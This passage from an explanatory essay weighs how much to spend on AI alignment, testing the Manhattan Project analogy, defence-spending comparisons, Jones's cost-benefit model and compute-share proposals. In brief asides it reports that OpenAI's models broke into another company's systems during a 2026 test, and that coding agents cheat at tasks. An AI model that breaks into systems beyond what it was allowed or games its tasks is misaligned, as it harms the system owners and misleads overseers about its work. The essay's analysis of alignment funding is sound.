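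Both premises hold. Hammond's $24 billion is below the $28–41 billion range given earlier, partly because it is in 2023 dollars, but even $41 billion spent in a single year would be 0.12% of GDP. Federal agencies have since directed $5 billion, about a fifth of Hammond's sum, to AI in science alone. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that the money covers 278 projects, or about $18 million each.

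The argument works only in constant dollars, though. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be expensive, at about $138 billion a year. An advocate can say that the project would be cheap today, or that the country once made a far greater effort, but the first claim refers to a budget in constant dollars and the second to a much larger budget based on share of GDP.

Hammond wanted the project to do five things:

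- bring the leading AI companies together to share their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules
- build secure government data centres with no connection to outside networks
- compel the companies to collaborate on alignment research, and to train and test risky models in those data centres
- give outside scientists access to large models so that they could study how the models work
- provide computing for the government's own models

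Most of the money would have gone on data centres and training runs. Hammond wanted the government to build models "far more powerful" than companies could afford, including ones that might be dangerous, so that researchers could see the dangers years in advance. Much of this would count as capabilities spending, although its purpose was safety. He accepted that such a training run might produce a superintelligence, but preferred to find that out under controlled conditions. Those conditions may be hard to guarantee. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, though Hammond's isolated data centres would have had much stricter controls.

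The plan also depended on the government outspending the companies. In 2023 that was realistic, because $24 billion would have paid for 120 training runs at $200 million each, Hammond's upper estimate for GPT-4. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together now invest $24 billion about every 12 days. The government could still afford that sum, but to get well ahead of the companies it would need something closer to the $244 billion a year in Berg and Ho's scenario, ten times Hammond's total in each year.

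Other parts of the plan would still be cheap. Hammond argued that studying the inside of models takes a lot of labour and that few researchers had full access to large ones. He cited an OpenAI experiment that used GPT-4 to explain the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. Only about 1,000, or 0.3%, received explanations that accounted for at least 80% of what they did. A few hundred million dollars a year could pay for much more of this work. Making companies disclose their plans or use government facilities mostly requires legislation.

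### Is alignment neglected?

Knight Lee compared alignment with US defence spending in *A better statement on AI risk*, a draft that Lee hoped AI experts would sign. A second version, *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, followed in April 2025 and lists one signatory, Lee. The argument has three premises:

1. Superintelligent AI threatens the United States as much as all military threats combined.
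2. The country spends $800 billion a year on its military and less than $0.1 billion on AI alignment and safety.
3. Spending on a threat should be roughly proportional to the risk.

Lee concludes that alignment is badly underfunded.

The $800 billion is rounded from $820 billion for 2024. The $0.1 billion is a loose upper limit. Lee's notes cite $10 million for the US government's AI safety institute and $0.1–0.2 billion for AI safety funding worldwide, so it is unclear whether the comparison is with US government funding or worldwide funding. The table separates the two and uses newer figures where possible. The $1 trillion is an assumed round figure that allows for growth in defence spending since 2024.

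| Comparison | Calculation ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lee's figures | 800 ÷ 0.1 | 8,000 |
| US defence and US government AI safety, 2024 | 820 ÷ 0.0175 | 47,000 |
| US defence, 2024, and all alignment spending, 2026 (middle) | 820 ÷ 0.806 | 1,017 |
| The same with defence at $1 trillion | 1,000 ÷ 0.806 | 1,241 |
| US defence, 2024, and all AI safety, 2026 (high) | 820 ÷ 8.27 | 99 |

The $17.5 million in the second row is the American institute's $10 million plus $7.5 million a year from the National Science Foundation. Little of that money was for alignment, so Lee's ratio is too low for government funding alone, but it is about eight times too high when all funders are counted.

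Lee uses the ratio to calculate how unlikely an AI catastrophe would have to be to justify the spending gap. If the military protects the country from a risk equivalent to an 8% chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, then spending 8,000 times less on AI makes sense only if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 8% ÷ 8,000 = 0.001%. Forecasters put it far higher. In a tournament held before ChatGPT came out, the median estimate was 2.1% among people with excellent forecasting records and 12% among AI experts. Even a 0.05% chance that the forecasters are right about a 2% risk implies a 0.001% risk, so a politician would have to be more than 99.95% sure that they are wrong to justify the gap.

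With the ratio of 1,017, the implied risk rises to about 0.008%. That is still far below all the forecasts, so updating the figures weakens the argument but does not defeat it.

The third premise is more doubtful. One commenter replied that a government only has to believe that military spending is 8,000 times more *helpful*, not that the military risk is 8,000 times larger. Lee had addressed this in a footnote, which assumes that a 10% budget increase reduces both risks by similar percentages. The disagreement is easier to see as a formula. Call the percentage by which risk falls when a budget grows by 1% its effectiveness. If the last dollar is to do equal good in both places, then:

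AI budget ÷ military budget = (AI risk ÷ military risk) × (AI effectiveness ÷ military effectiveness)

If military risk is 8% (Lee's figure), AI risk is 2.1% (the lowest forecast), and spending is equally effective against both, the AI budget should be $820 billion × 2.1 ÷ 8 = $215 billion a year. That is more than 1.5 times what the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would provide. At an AI company's costs, it would pay for about 120,000 researchers, while the field now has perhaps a thousand.

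If spending on AI risk is 100 times less effective, the formula gives $2.2 billion, or 2.7 times the middle estimate of current alignment spending. It would give today's $0.8 billion only if the spending were about 270 times less effective. Lee's premises therefore support a larger budget even with the 100-fold reduction, but the size of that budget depends almost entirely on how effective the spending is, which nobody has measured.

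Lee responds to this uncertainty by averaging over the possible outcomes. If there is a 50% chance that money reduces AI risk as well as it reduces military risk, and a 50% chance that it does nothing, its expected effectiveness is half that of military spending, not a hundredth. This is a good reason to spend the first few billion dollars but a poor one to spend the 200th billion, because each extra dollar does less good once the field runs out of capable people.

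The military budget is also an odd standard for someone with Lee's views. Lee attributes the gap between the two budgets to "habit", saying that fear of invasion has faded while military spending has stayed high. If that is true, the military budget doesn't show how much should be spent on a threat, and a politician could make the two budgets consistent by cutting it. The commenter who objected to the third premise also pointed out that military spending rewards politicians' constituents. And most of a military budget pays for troops, equipment and operations rather than research. A country can spend far more on its roads than on studying road surfaces without neglecting that research.

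Comparisons with the bomb have the same weakness. Alignment looks neglected beside the whole Manhattan Project and adequately funded beside the project's research alone.

Lee has a better argument that does not depend on the military. If safety depends on a race between alignment and capabilities, then the same extra money helps the smaller side more. In the letter's figures, another $1 billion for each would multiply alignment funding five to ten times but raise capabilities funding by at most 0.5%. With the 2026 figures, alignment funding would grow 2.2-fold, from $0.8 billion to $1.8 billion, while $730 billion of AI investment would grow by 0.14%. Alignment funding has grown so much that each extra billion matters less than it did, but the imbalance remains. The argument assumes that relative funding decides the race, so a lack of ideas or experienced researchers would weaken it.

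### Would a project of that size solve alignment?

Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the technology company AE Studio, makes the most ambitious claim. In *How Trump can make AI safe*, a Las Vegas Review-Journal opinion piece from about the start of 2025, he writes that a Manhattan Project "can ensure" that AI systems reliably serve American interests and values. The reasoning behind such claims is roughly that the bomb was a very hard scientific problem that a huge government project solved within a few years, and that alignment is the same kind of problem, so a project of the same size should solve it too.

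One success is weak evidence for a general rule, especially when people choose examples because they succeeded. Wellerstein mentions the American "War on Cancer", which advocates rarely invoke because cancer is still a major killer. He thinks its reputation as a failure may be unfair, since doctors can now treat many cancers. But the campaign shows that a large programme can produce a great deal of knowledge without ending the problem it was meant to solve.

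Energy research is a closer test. Between 1974 and 2008, American federal programmes spent more than five times as much on it as the Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for inflation. According to the Congressional Research Service, people have generally viewed those programmes as less successful than the bomb and the moon landings. It found two important differences between the energy programmes and those two projects, and more money would not remove either.

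The first was the goal. The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb, and Apollo had to land people on the moon and bring them back. Energy researchers were supposed to diversify the country's energy sources, make commercially competitive products and protect the environment. Progress on one of these goals could set back another. A 2009 bill for a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" had seven technical targets, including cheap efficient vehicles, fusion power and a way to keep radioactive waste harmless for 5,000 years. The House voted 256 to 172 against an attempt to adopt it.

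The second difference was the customer. The government used the bombs and moon rockets itself, so they did not need to attract buyers, whereas private companies and households decide whether to use a new energy technology. Some experts told Congress's researchers that regulation and economic incentives did more to spread such technologies than the invention of new ones did.

Alignment looks more like energy research on both counts. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three goals that researchers call alignment: making AI carry out its tasks reliably, keeping it from worsening harmful social trends, and preventing powerful AI from pursuing goals that would lead it to take control. These can conflict. Making a chatbot invent fewer facts serves the first two goals, but some researchers who worry about a takeover would object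 because it also makes AI more competent. A director of an alignment project would have to choose between such goals, a decision Groves did not face in building the bomb.

The customers would mostly be AI companies. They have good reasons to adopt a technique that stops a coding agent from cheating, since users complain about it, but less reason to adopt one that makes a model slower or delays its release. The government could require companies to use such techniques, as Hammond proposed, but then the programme's success would depend on the law as well as the research.

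### Can alignment be "solved" at all?

The comparison with the bomb also assumes that alignment has an end point. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), Friederich and Dung question five assumptions behind talk of "solving" alignment: that a system is either aligned or not, that alignment is a single natural category, that it is mainly a technical problem, that it is realistically achievable, and that researchers can clearly define how to measure it. They worry that such talk encourages irresponsibly fast AI development. A government that expects a solution by a certain date may let companies build systems that are safe only if researchers find one.

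Großmann (2026) goes further in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that alignment has no fixed target because human values differ and change, partly under the influence of AI itself. Even with a fixed target, no general procedure can check that every sufficiently complex system meets it in all circumstances. For some types of system the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program could always give the right answer. Systems that are each aligned can also do harm together, for example by competing.

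The results about checking concern only the worst case, and Großmann accepts that narrow goals are achievable under restricted conditions. Engineers can't check every possible computer program either, but they still write software for aircraft. The argument is convincing against a final certificate that AI will be safe forever, but it gives little reason to think that research can't reduce the risk. Großmann still regards alignment as an important form of risk control.

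If alignment needs continual work as AI and society change, funders should budget by the year rather than set a single total. The $32 billion spent on the bomb would pay for alignment research at this year's rate for about 40 years.

### Secrecy and mission creep

Some of what made the Manhattan Project succeed would be hard or unwise to repeat. Wellerstein considers secrecy its defining feature. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and the early money came from the president's discretionary funds. Nobody outside a small circle could object when the cost reached five times Bush's estimate. An alignment programme with a public budget would have to explain such an overrun to Congress.

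Secrecy also hid a change of purpose. The scientists began the work because they feared a German bomb, and they saw their own bomb as a deterrent. By 1945 the project's leaders mostly assumed they would use the bomb, and their target had become Japan. Fewer than a dozen people handled questions of wartime policy. When scientists in Chicago tried to start a discussion of the change, those in charge never took their proposals seriously. The purpose of a secret alignment project that owned the world's most powerful models could change in a similar way. A government under pressure from a rival might start using the models before anyone had made them safe.

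Another reason for an alignment programme to be open is that a method for making AI safe does the most good when every developer uses it, whereas a bomb design was valuable to the United States partly because other countries lacked it. Even the Manhattan Project was less successful at keeping secrets from the Soviet Union, whose spies infiltrated it deeply, than from Congress.

Wellerstein suggests the Human Genome Project as a better model for some kinds of research, because it brought together government laboratories, universities and companies and produced tools that others could use. Coral recommends the same model for AI in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*. Shared tools would suit alignment well, but the genome project had a measurable endpoint, which alignment lacks.

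### The advocates' best reply

Advocates can answer much of this by dropping the word "ensure", since a project can be worth funding without being certain to succeed. A few tens of billions of dollars could be very well spent if it raised the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by even a percentage point or two. Precedent can't settle whether it would be, so that judgment needs a cost-benefit model, such as the one by the economist Charles Jones.

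They can also point out that Wellerstein makes an exception for an existential threat comparable to the fear of a Nazi atomic bomb, which he thinks could justify another Manhattan Project. Many advocates see advanced AI as such a threat. His objections to secrecy and poor oversight would still apply, but as reasons to run the project differently.

Groves did not know which method of producing bomb material would work, so he paid for several at once. Rosenblatt likewise wants to fund many unconventional approaches to alignment in parallel. This is the best use of the analogy, because it concerns how to spend money under uncertainty rather than how much to spend. However, Groves was choosing between known physical processes whose output could be measured, while an alignment funder may not be able to tell which approach is working.

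Lee makes a similar point with an imaginary country whose enemies have built drone swarms that can destroy all its tanks and ships. No defence has worked so far, and the experts disagree about what to try. Lee argues that the country should keep spending and explore every possibility, because someone might still find a defence. A critic in the comments replied that only concrete plans "translate into a budget". Both can be right if funding comes in stages. Exploratory research needs money before anyone has a plan, but much less than carrying out a plan would.

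The government funded the bomb in roughly this way, with small research grants first and almost all of the spending after 1942. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* says a similar jump in alignment spending would require a limited set of theories and tools that give a broad roadmap, and agreement among leading scientists that building AI without one is dangerous. Its author doubts that many top scientists would join a project that started before those conditions were met. On this reading, the precedent supports a large increase in exploratory research now and a Manhattan-sized budget only if that research finds something worth building.

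### What recent calls ask for

Few advocates of a Manhattan-scale programme name a budget, and some earlier ones gave its size in staff instead. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) called for an international project "even more ambitious" than the original. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* proposed hundreds to thousands of researchers and engineers, with computing power to match that of the top companies. At an AI company's costs, 1,000 such staff would need $1.8 billion a year.

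In *A+AI*, Byrd (2024) suggested thousands to tens of thousands of researchers and compared them with the Manhattan Project's 40,500 workers outside construction. Most of those workers probably ran plants, so the comparison exaggerates how many scientists the bomb needed. Ten thousand researchers would cost $4 billion a year at a modest nonprofit's rates and $17.8 billion at a company's.

The calls of 2025 and 2026 are no more precise about money:

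| Call | What it is for | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt, about early 2025 | Many parallel approaches to alignment | None named |
| Lee, April 2025 | Alignment spending in proportion to risk | None named; the rule implies up to $215 billion a year at a 2.1% risk |
| Chessen and Martell, April 2025 | An Apollo-style AGI programme | About $100 billion a year as a comparison, with no share given for safety |
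| Resolution, 2026 | Automated alignment research | $100–150 million at first, possibly ten times as much later |

Resolution is a single organisation and does not call itself a Manhattan Project, but it has the most concrete plan of the four. Even its largest target, about $1.5 billion, is 5% of what the Manhattan Project cost. Safety and security research is one of seven parts of Chessen and Martell's proposed programme, which also includes energy production and teaching people to use AI.

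The best-known official proposal for an AI Manhattan Project is aimed at capabilities rather than alignment. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI but gave no specific investment strategy (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). Some people who take the risks of AI very seriously opposed the idea. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI warned that it could backfire (Nolan 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*).

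A smaller alternative is a permanent public body. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes one that would warn the government of urgent threats and fund research on alignment and control. A permanent body suits a problem that needs continual work better than a crash programme would, and the government would not have to promise a solution.

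### Does the field already have enough money?

Weiss-Blatt's total of $2.879 billion supports the opposite argument, that groups worried about AI risk are not short of money and that their influence reflects their wealth. These groups have received or expect billions of dollars, which is a great deal for a small movement. The argument has had political consequences. The Trump administration has attacked effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much AI safety funding, for spreading fear of AI, while the administration's critics call the attacks a distraction from growing public concern (Forlini 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

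Even if the total counted every dollar only once, it would include several years of spending and a lot of campaigning, so it could not show that alignment research has enough money this year. It is also a large number without a benchmark. It is 9% of the Manhattan Project's cost, and the four big technology companies invest that much in about a day and a half. These comparisons, which make the total look tiny, are no more apt than Lee's comparison with the military.

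The right benchmark depends on what Weiss-Blatt is claiming. If the claim is that the movement has too much political influence, the total should be compared with what AI companies spend on lobbying and advertising. If the claim is that alignment research needs no more money, the relevant benchmark is how much good work goes unfunded.

The critics have some evidence on that second point. In *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving publicly calls for people to start ambitious AI safety projects and says there are critical problems "that no one owns". A funder that has to advertise for founders is probably shorter of people than of money. But this means only that the field has trouble absorbing more money quickly, not that enough people are working on AI safety.

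The claim that donors manufactured the concern about AI is harder to sustain. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. According to Fortune (2026), they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories work for companies that stand to make money from faster progress, though some may share ideas or friends with the donors. They also asked for government help, which no alignment budget would provide.

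## Is there a better basis for a budget than a historical parallel?

A cost-benefit calculation is a better basis, because it compares what a reduction in risk is worth with what it costs. It can't yet give a precise budget, because nobody knows how much the risk falls for each dollar spent. The best-known calculation, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, also appears to contain a mix-up between years and decades, which makes its answers too high.

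### What would it be worth to remove the risk?

Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person. American GDP per person is around $86,000 (Gilson, 2026), so each person should be willing to give up more than a year's output. Spread over two decades, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year.

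At $100,000 for each of 340 million Americans, removing the whole risk would be worth $34 trillion, more than 1,000 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much.

Jones supports the calculation with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At the same rate, a 1% risk would justify spending 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade. Jones does not rely heavily on this comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody showed that 4% was the right amount. The 4% was also output that people gave up by staying at home, not a research budget, so the closest equivalent for AI might be the cost of slowing its development.

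*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses another economic model and reaches a similarly large figure. It finds that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid existential risk, even using the low estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. This figure also measures what avoiding the risk is worth, and doesn't show that spending that amount would remove it.

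Governments don't necessarily value preventing extinction as the sum of the individual lives saved. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion on asteroid defence to lower the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. That implies $3 billion ÷ (340 million × 0.000012) = about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the value Jones's model uses after allowing for age. Chevalier suggests that the public may find small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may leave the spending to others because everyone benefits from a deflected asteroid. Both problems could be worse for AI. Low spending in the past was not necessarily right, but it makes a budget of several per cent of GDP look politically unlikely.

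### Jones's model

In the model, a typical person divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. A single catastrophe may kill everyone at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses *x* to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(x) is the probability of catastrophe, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts the future. Spending more means consuming less now but having a better chance of living to enjoy V. The best level of spending satisfies:

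u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is what the last dollar would be worth as consumption, and the right side is what it is worth as safety. Jones assumes that risk falls with spending along this curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk is δ₀ with no spending and falls to (1 − φ)δ₀ with unlimited spending, because money can remove only a fraction φ of it. The constant α sets how fast the risk falls as spending rises. Jones calculates it as α = −T × ln(1 − ξ), where T is the length of the period in years and ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's entire GDP would remove.

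| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of risk that money can remove, φ | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, ξ | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives, T | 10 | 5–20 |

The baseline case works out as follows:

- Effectiveness: α = −10 × ln(0.5) = 6.93
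- Removable risk: 0.5 × 1% = 0.005
- Value of life: $10 million is about 180 years of average consumption. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have 30 left after the decade, so 180 × 30/40 = 135
- Discounted at 1% a year for ten years: 135 × 0.904 = 122
- Product: 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 = 4.23

Jones assumes that an extra dollar matters more to people as they consume less, which adds the factor (1 − x)² when income is set to 1 and x is the share spent. The best share then solves e^(6.93x) = 4.23 × (1 − x)². Both sides equal about 3.0 at x = 0.158, so the best share is 15.8% of GDP a year.

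Halving the risk to 0.5% lowers the best share to 8.3%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share is 5.9%. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. More effective spending can lower the best share because society needs less of it. When a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best share is 12.5%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the table and no weight on future generations. The average result was 8.1% of GDP a year, and spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of the runs. The abstract of the book chapter version keeps the 1% conclusion.

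In a third of the runs, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the product in the example is below 1, because even the first dollar then does more good as consumption. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would fall from 4.23 to 0.42. It would also fall below 1 if spending were a fifth as effective.

### Years and decades

The baseline answer fails a simple check. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth 0.25% × $10 million = $25,000 per person, which is less than the cost of about $86,000 per person.

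Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years does no better. It costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $136,000 per person, and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model uses ten years of spending to calculate how far risk falls, but compares the result with only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of lost consumption divides the product by ten, which has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller. The baseline product becomes 0.42, and the best level of spending is zero.

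The danger of losing track of units is clearer in a restatement of the model by Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (dated 2023, which must be a slip, since the slides discuss the 2025 paper) reduces the condition to a requirement that the last dollar per person cut the risk by one in ten million. With the baseline inputs, even the first dollar per person cuts it by only 0.4 in ten million.

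The table compares the two versions. Its 5% and 10% rows apply the same formula to the median answers in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites.

| Case | Jones's formula, % of GDP a year | With all ten years counted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2 | 0 |
| More effective spending (ξ = 80%) | 12.5 | 0 |
| One future generation counted | 29.5 | 4.9 |
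| 5% risk | 32.6 | 8.3 |
| 10% risk | 39.5 | 15.8 |

Jones published results for twelve cases, and spending stays above zero only in the one with a future generation. A rough calculation over the ranges he used in his simulations gives positive spending in about 15% of cases instead of 67%. If the risk could be as high as 10%, as in one of his variants, the share is about 50% instead of 87%.

The headline figure of at least 1% of GDP therefore still holds for anyone who puts the risk above about 2.6% and keeps the other inputs at their baseline. If the survey is sound, many AI researchers put the risk above that level. Lashkari lists several biases that might affect the survey and quotes Weiss-Blatt's complaint that people already worried about existential risk funded, worded and analysed it.

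### How much does risk fall per dollar?

The other way to defend the 1% is to assume that spending works better than Jones supposes. In his model, the first $100 billion reduces risk only slightly more than the next $100 billion. Research money usually does more good at the start, when the most promising ideas are still unfunded. If that is true here, a calculation based on a whole year's GDP is of little use for estimating what the first few billion dollars would achieve.

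A simpler formula uses the elasticity, which is the effectiveness from Lee's argument (the percentage fall in risk for 1% more spending). If the elasticity is constant, each doubling of the budget removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so returns diminish steadily:

best annual budget = elasticity × risk × value of all lives ÷ years

At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. For a 1% risk over ten years and an elasticity of 0.01, the budget would be 0.01 × 1% × $3,400 trillion ÷ 10 = $34 billion a year.

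| Elasticity | 1% risk after doubling the budget | Best annual budget | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.933% | $340 billion | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.993% | $34 billion | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.9993% | $3.4 billion | 0.01% |
| 0.0001 | 0.99993% | $0.34 billion | 0.001% |

Current alignment spending, about $0.8 billion a year, falls between the last two rows. The budget is proportional to the elasticity, so a 100-fold error in the elasticity causes a 100-fold error in the budget. The budget is just as sensitive to the risk, but estimates of the risk at least exist. The value of life varies only from $5 million to $15 million in Jones's simulations.

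Jones uses 0.01 in a rough version of his calculation and says the effect is plausibly at least that large. He gets 1.8% of GDP from it, mostly because of the same mismatch of units. Lashkari's slides have two question marks over the number. No experiment supports this or any other value. Nobody can measure how far a year of research reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe, whereas NASA could measure the change in an asteroid's path after crashing a spacecraft into it in 2022.

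The benefits of alignment funding might not rise smoothly with spending. Half the Manhattan Project's budget might have produced no bomb before the war ended, and an alignment programme could similarly achieve little until it reached a certain size. More spending could even do harm. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* said they would be very concerned that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off, noting that many people who work on AI risk accuse each other of increasing it.

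The calculation can still show how little a programme has to achieve. A $32 billion project, the size of the Manhattan Project, would pay for itself if it lowered the risk to Americans by $32 billion ÷ $3,400 trillion, or about one in 100,000. That is a low bar for anyone who thinks the risk is around 1% and that research can reduce it at all. But nobody can check a reduction that small, so an advocate can easily claim that almost any project would achieve it.

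### Is AI safety underfunded a thousandfold?

The post with that comment is the source of a much-quoted version of Jones's result. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so three of them make a factor of 1,000. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), the post's pseudonymous author, compares 1–8% of American GDP, given as $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, with worldwide AI safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024. The post concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more. (The upper figure should be higher, since 8% of GDP would be about $2.3 trillion on the same basis.)

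The ratio is smaller with newer figures. One per cent of GDP is now $330 billion, which is 409 times the middle estimate of alignment spending in 2026 and 40 times the high estimate for all AI safety. The AI safety figure is arguably the fairer comparison, because the risk Jones considers includes people using AI to design a virus, which alignment alone would not prevent. In his August slides, Jones also gives a lower target, a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, which he says is straightforward to justify. That is 124 times the middle estimate for alignment and 12 times the high estimate for AI safety.

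Even a correct ratio of totals would not show how much good the next dollar does. In Jones's baseline, the product of 4.23 means that the first dollar of safety spending returns about $4.23 in benefits. Returns then fall until the last dollar, at 15.8% of GDP, returns exactly one dollar. So even when a budget is thousands of times too small by this model, the next dollar returns only about $4, or 42 cents after counting all ten years.

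Steeper diminishing returns would raise the value of the next dollar and lower the ideal total. With an elasticity of 0.01, the ideal total is $34 billion, 42 times current alignment spending, and the next dollar spent today returns about $42. A donor deciding where to give $1 million should care about that return, while a government planning a ten-year programme also needs to know how quickly it falls as spending grows. At an AI company's cost per researcher, 1% of GDP would pay for about 185,000 researchers, far more than the field could hire soon.

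The best use of a dollar also depends on the alternatives. Midtermist12, another commenter, notes that some charities save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, which is 1/2,000 of the $10 million in the model. That comparison matters to a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible, but it does not refute Jones, because the $10 million is the most a government would pay to save a life, not the cost of saving one. Impatient_Longtermist replies that Jones was trying to persuade policymakers in terms they already use.

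### A fixed share of research

Another approach ties safety funding to the size of the AI industry, which avoids having to estimate the risk. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) calls on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The paper describes this as comparable to what funders spend on capabilities, but offers no calculation to support a third over a quarter or a half.

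If the three main developers spend $30 billion a year on research computing, as guessed earlier, a third of that would be $10 billion. This is about 19 times the middle estimate of what companies spend on alignment, though Bengio and colleagues would also count evaluations, defences against misuse and work on bias toward the third.

Later proposals set shares of computing power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of ideas from a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that the US government require companies to use at least 70% of their computing for customers and 25% for safety. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise if the rule worked. Companies would have to publish most of the results, so a firm that secretly used its safety share for capabilities research would help its competitors. Companies could also donate their safety share to nonprofits.

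A quarter of all computing is a more demanding target than a third of research computing. Suppose a company uses 50% of its computing for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Giving safety a third of the research computing would raise its share to 18% of all computing. AI Futures Project's 25% would be 45% of the company's research computing. The full proposal also leaves only 5% of all computing for capabilities research, so safety would get five-sixths of the computing used for research.

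*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing. In an example with a slightly looser limit, capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while other research rises only from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed computing goes to customers. A cap like this slows AI development without forcing companies to fund more safety work than they can use.

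Some proposed shares for safety also rest on analogies. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) chose 25% partly because safety often accounts for 20–30% of the cost of building a nuclear plant. (ECI is an index of AI capabilities, and the post puts GPT-6 Astra at 169.) The objection to the Manhattan Project comparison applies here too, because engineers know how to build a containment dome, whereas much of alignment is still research.

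The most detailed economic analysis of such shares, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), models a company that can take computing for safety work from either customers or capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety work more time but delays the benefits of better AI. In Gan's baseline, the company should take it only from customers if they would receive more than 63.5% of the company's computing once development finished. Otherwise, it should take some from capabilities research too.

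In Gan's scenario, shifting computing from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures are not forecasts. They depend on an assumed rate at which computing turns into safety, and Jones's model depends on the same unknown rate.

### What each method needs to know

| Method | Facts it needs | Least certain input | Annual budget it gives |
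|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan parallel | Wartime accounts, price indexes, GDP | Whether alignment resembles building a bomb | $6.4 billion (average year) to $138 billion (peak share of GDP) |
| Cost-benefit model | Size and timing of the risk, value of a life | How much risk falls per dollar | $0.34 billion to $340 billion, at a 1% risk |
| Fixed share | Companies' research budgets, a definition of safety work | Why that share is the right one | About $10 billion, at a third of the main developers' research computing |

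The Manhattan parallel has by far the best data, but none of it concerns AI risk. If forecasters halved their estimates of that risk, the cost-benefit budget would fall by half, but the budgets based on the parallel and on a fixed share would stay the same. The fixed share does have practical advantages, because it grows with the industry and an auditor could enforce it without settling how dangerous AI is.

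The cost-benefit model is more useful for decisions that funders can revise. A government could start by spending a few billion dollars a year, which would be worthwhile at a 1% risk even if the elasticity were only about 0.001. Each year, it could ask independent forecasters how much they think the money has reduced the risk. Their answers would be subjective, but they would estimate the quantity that the budget depends on.
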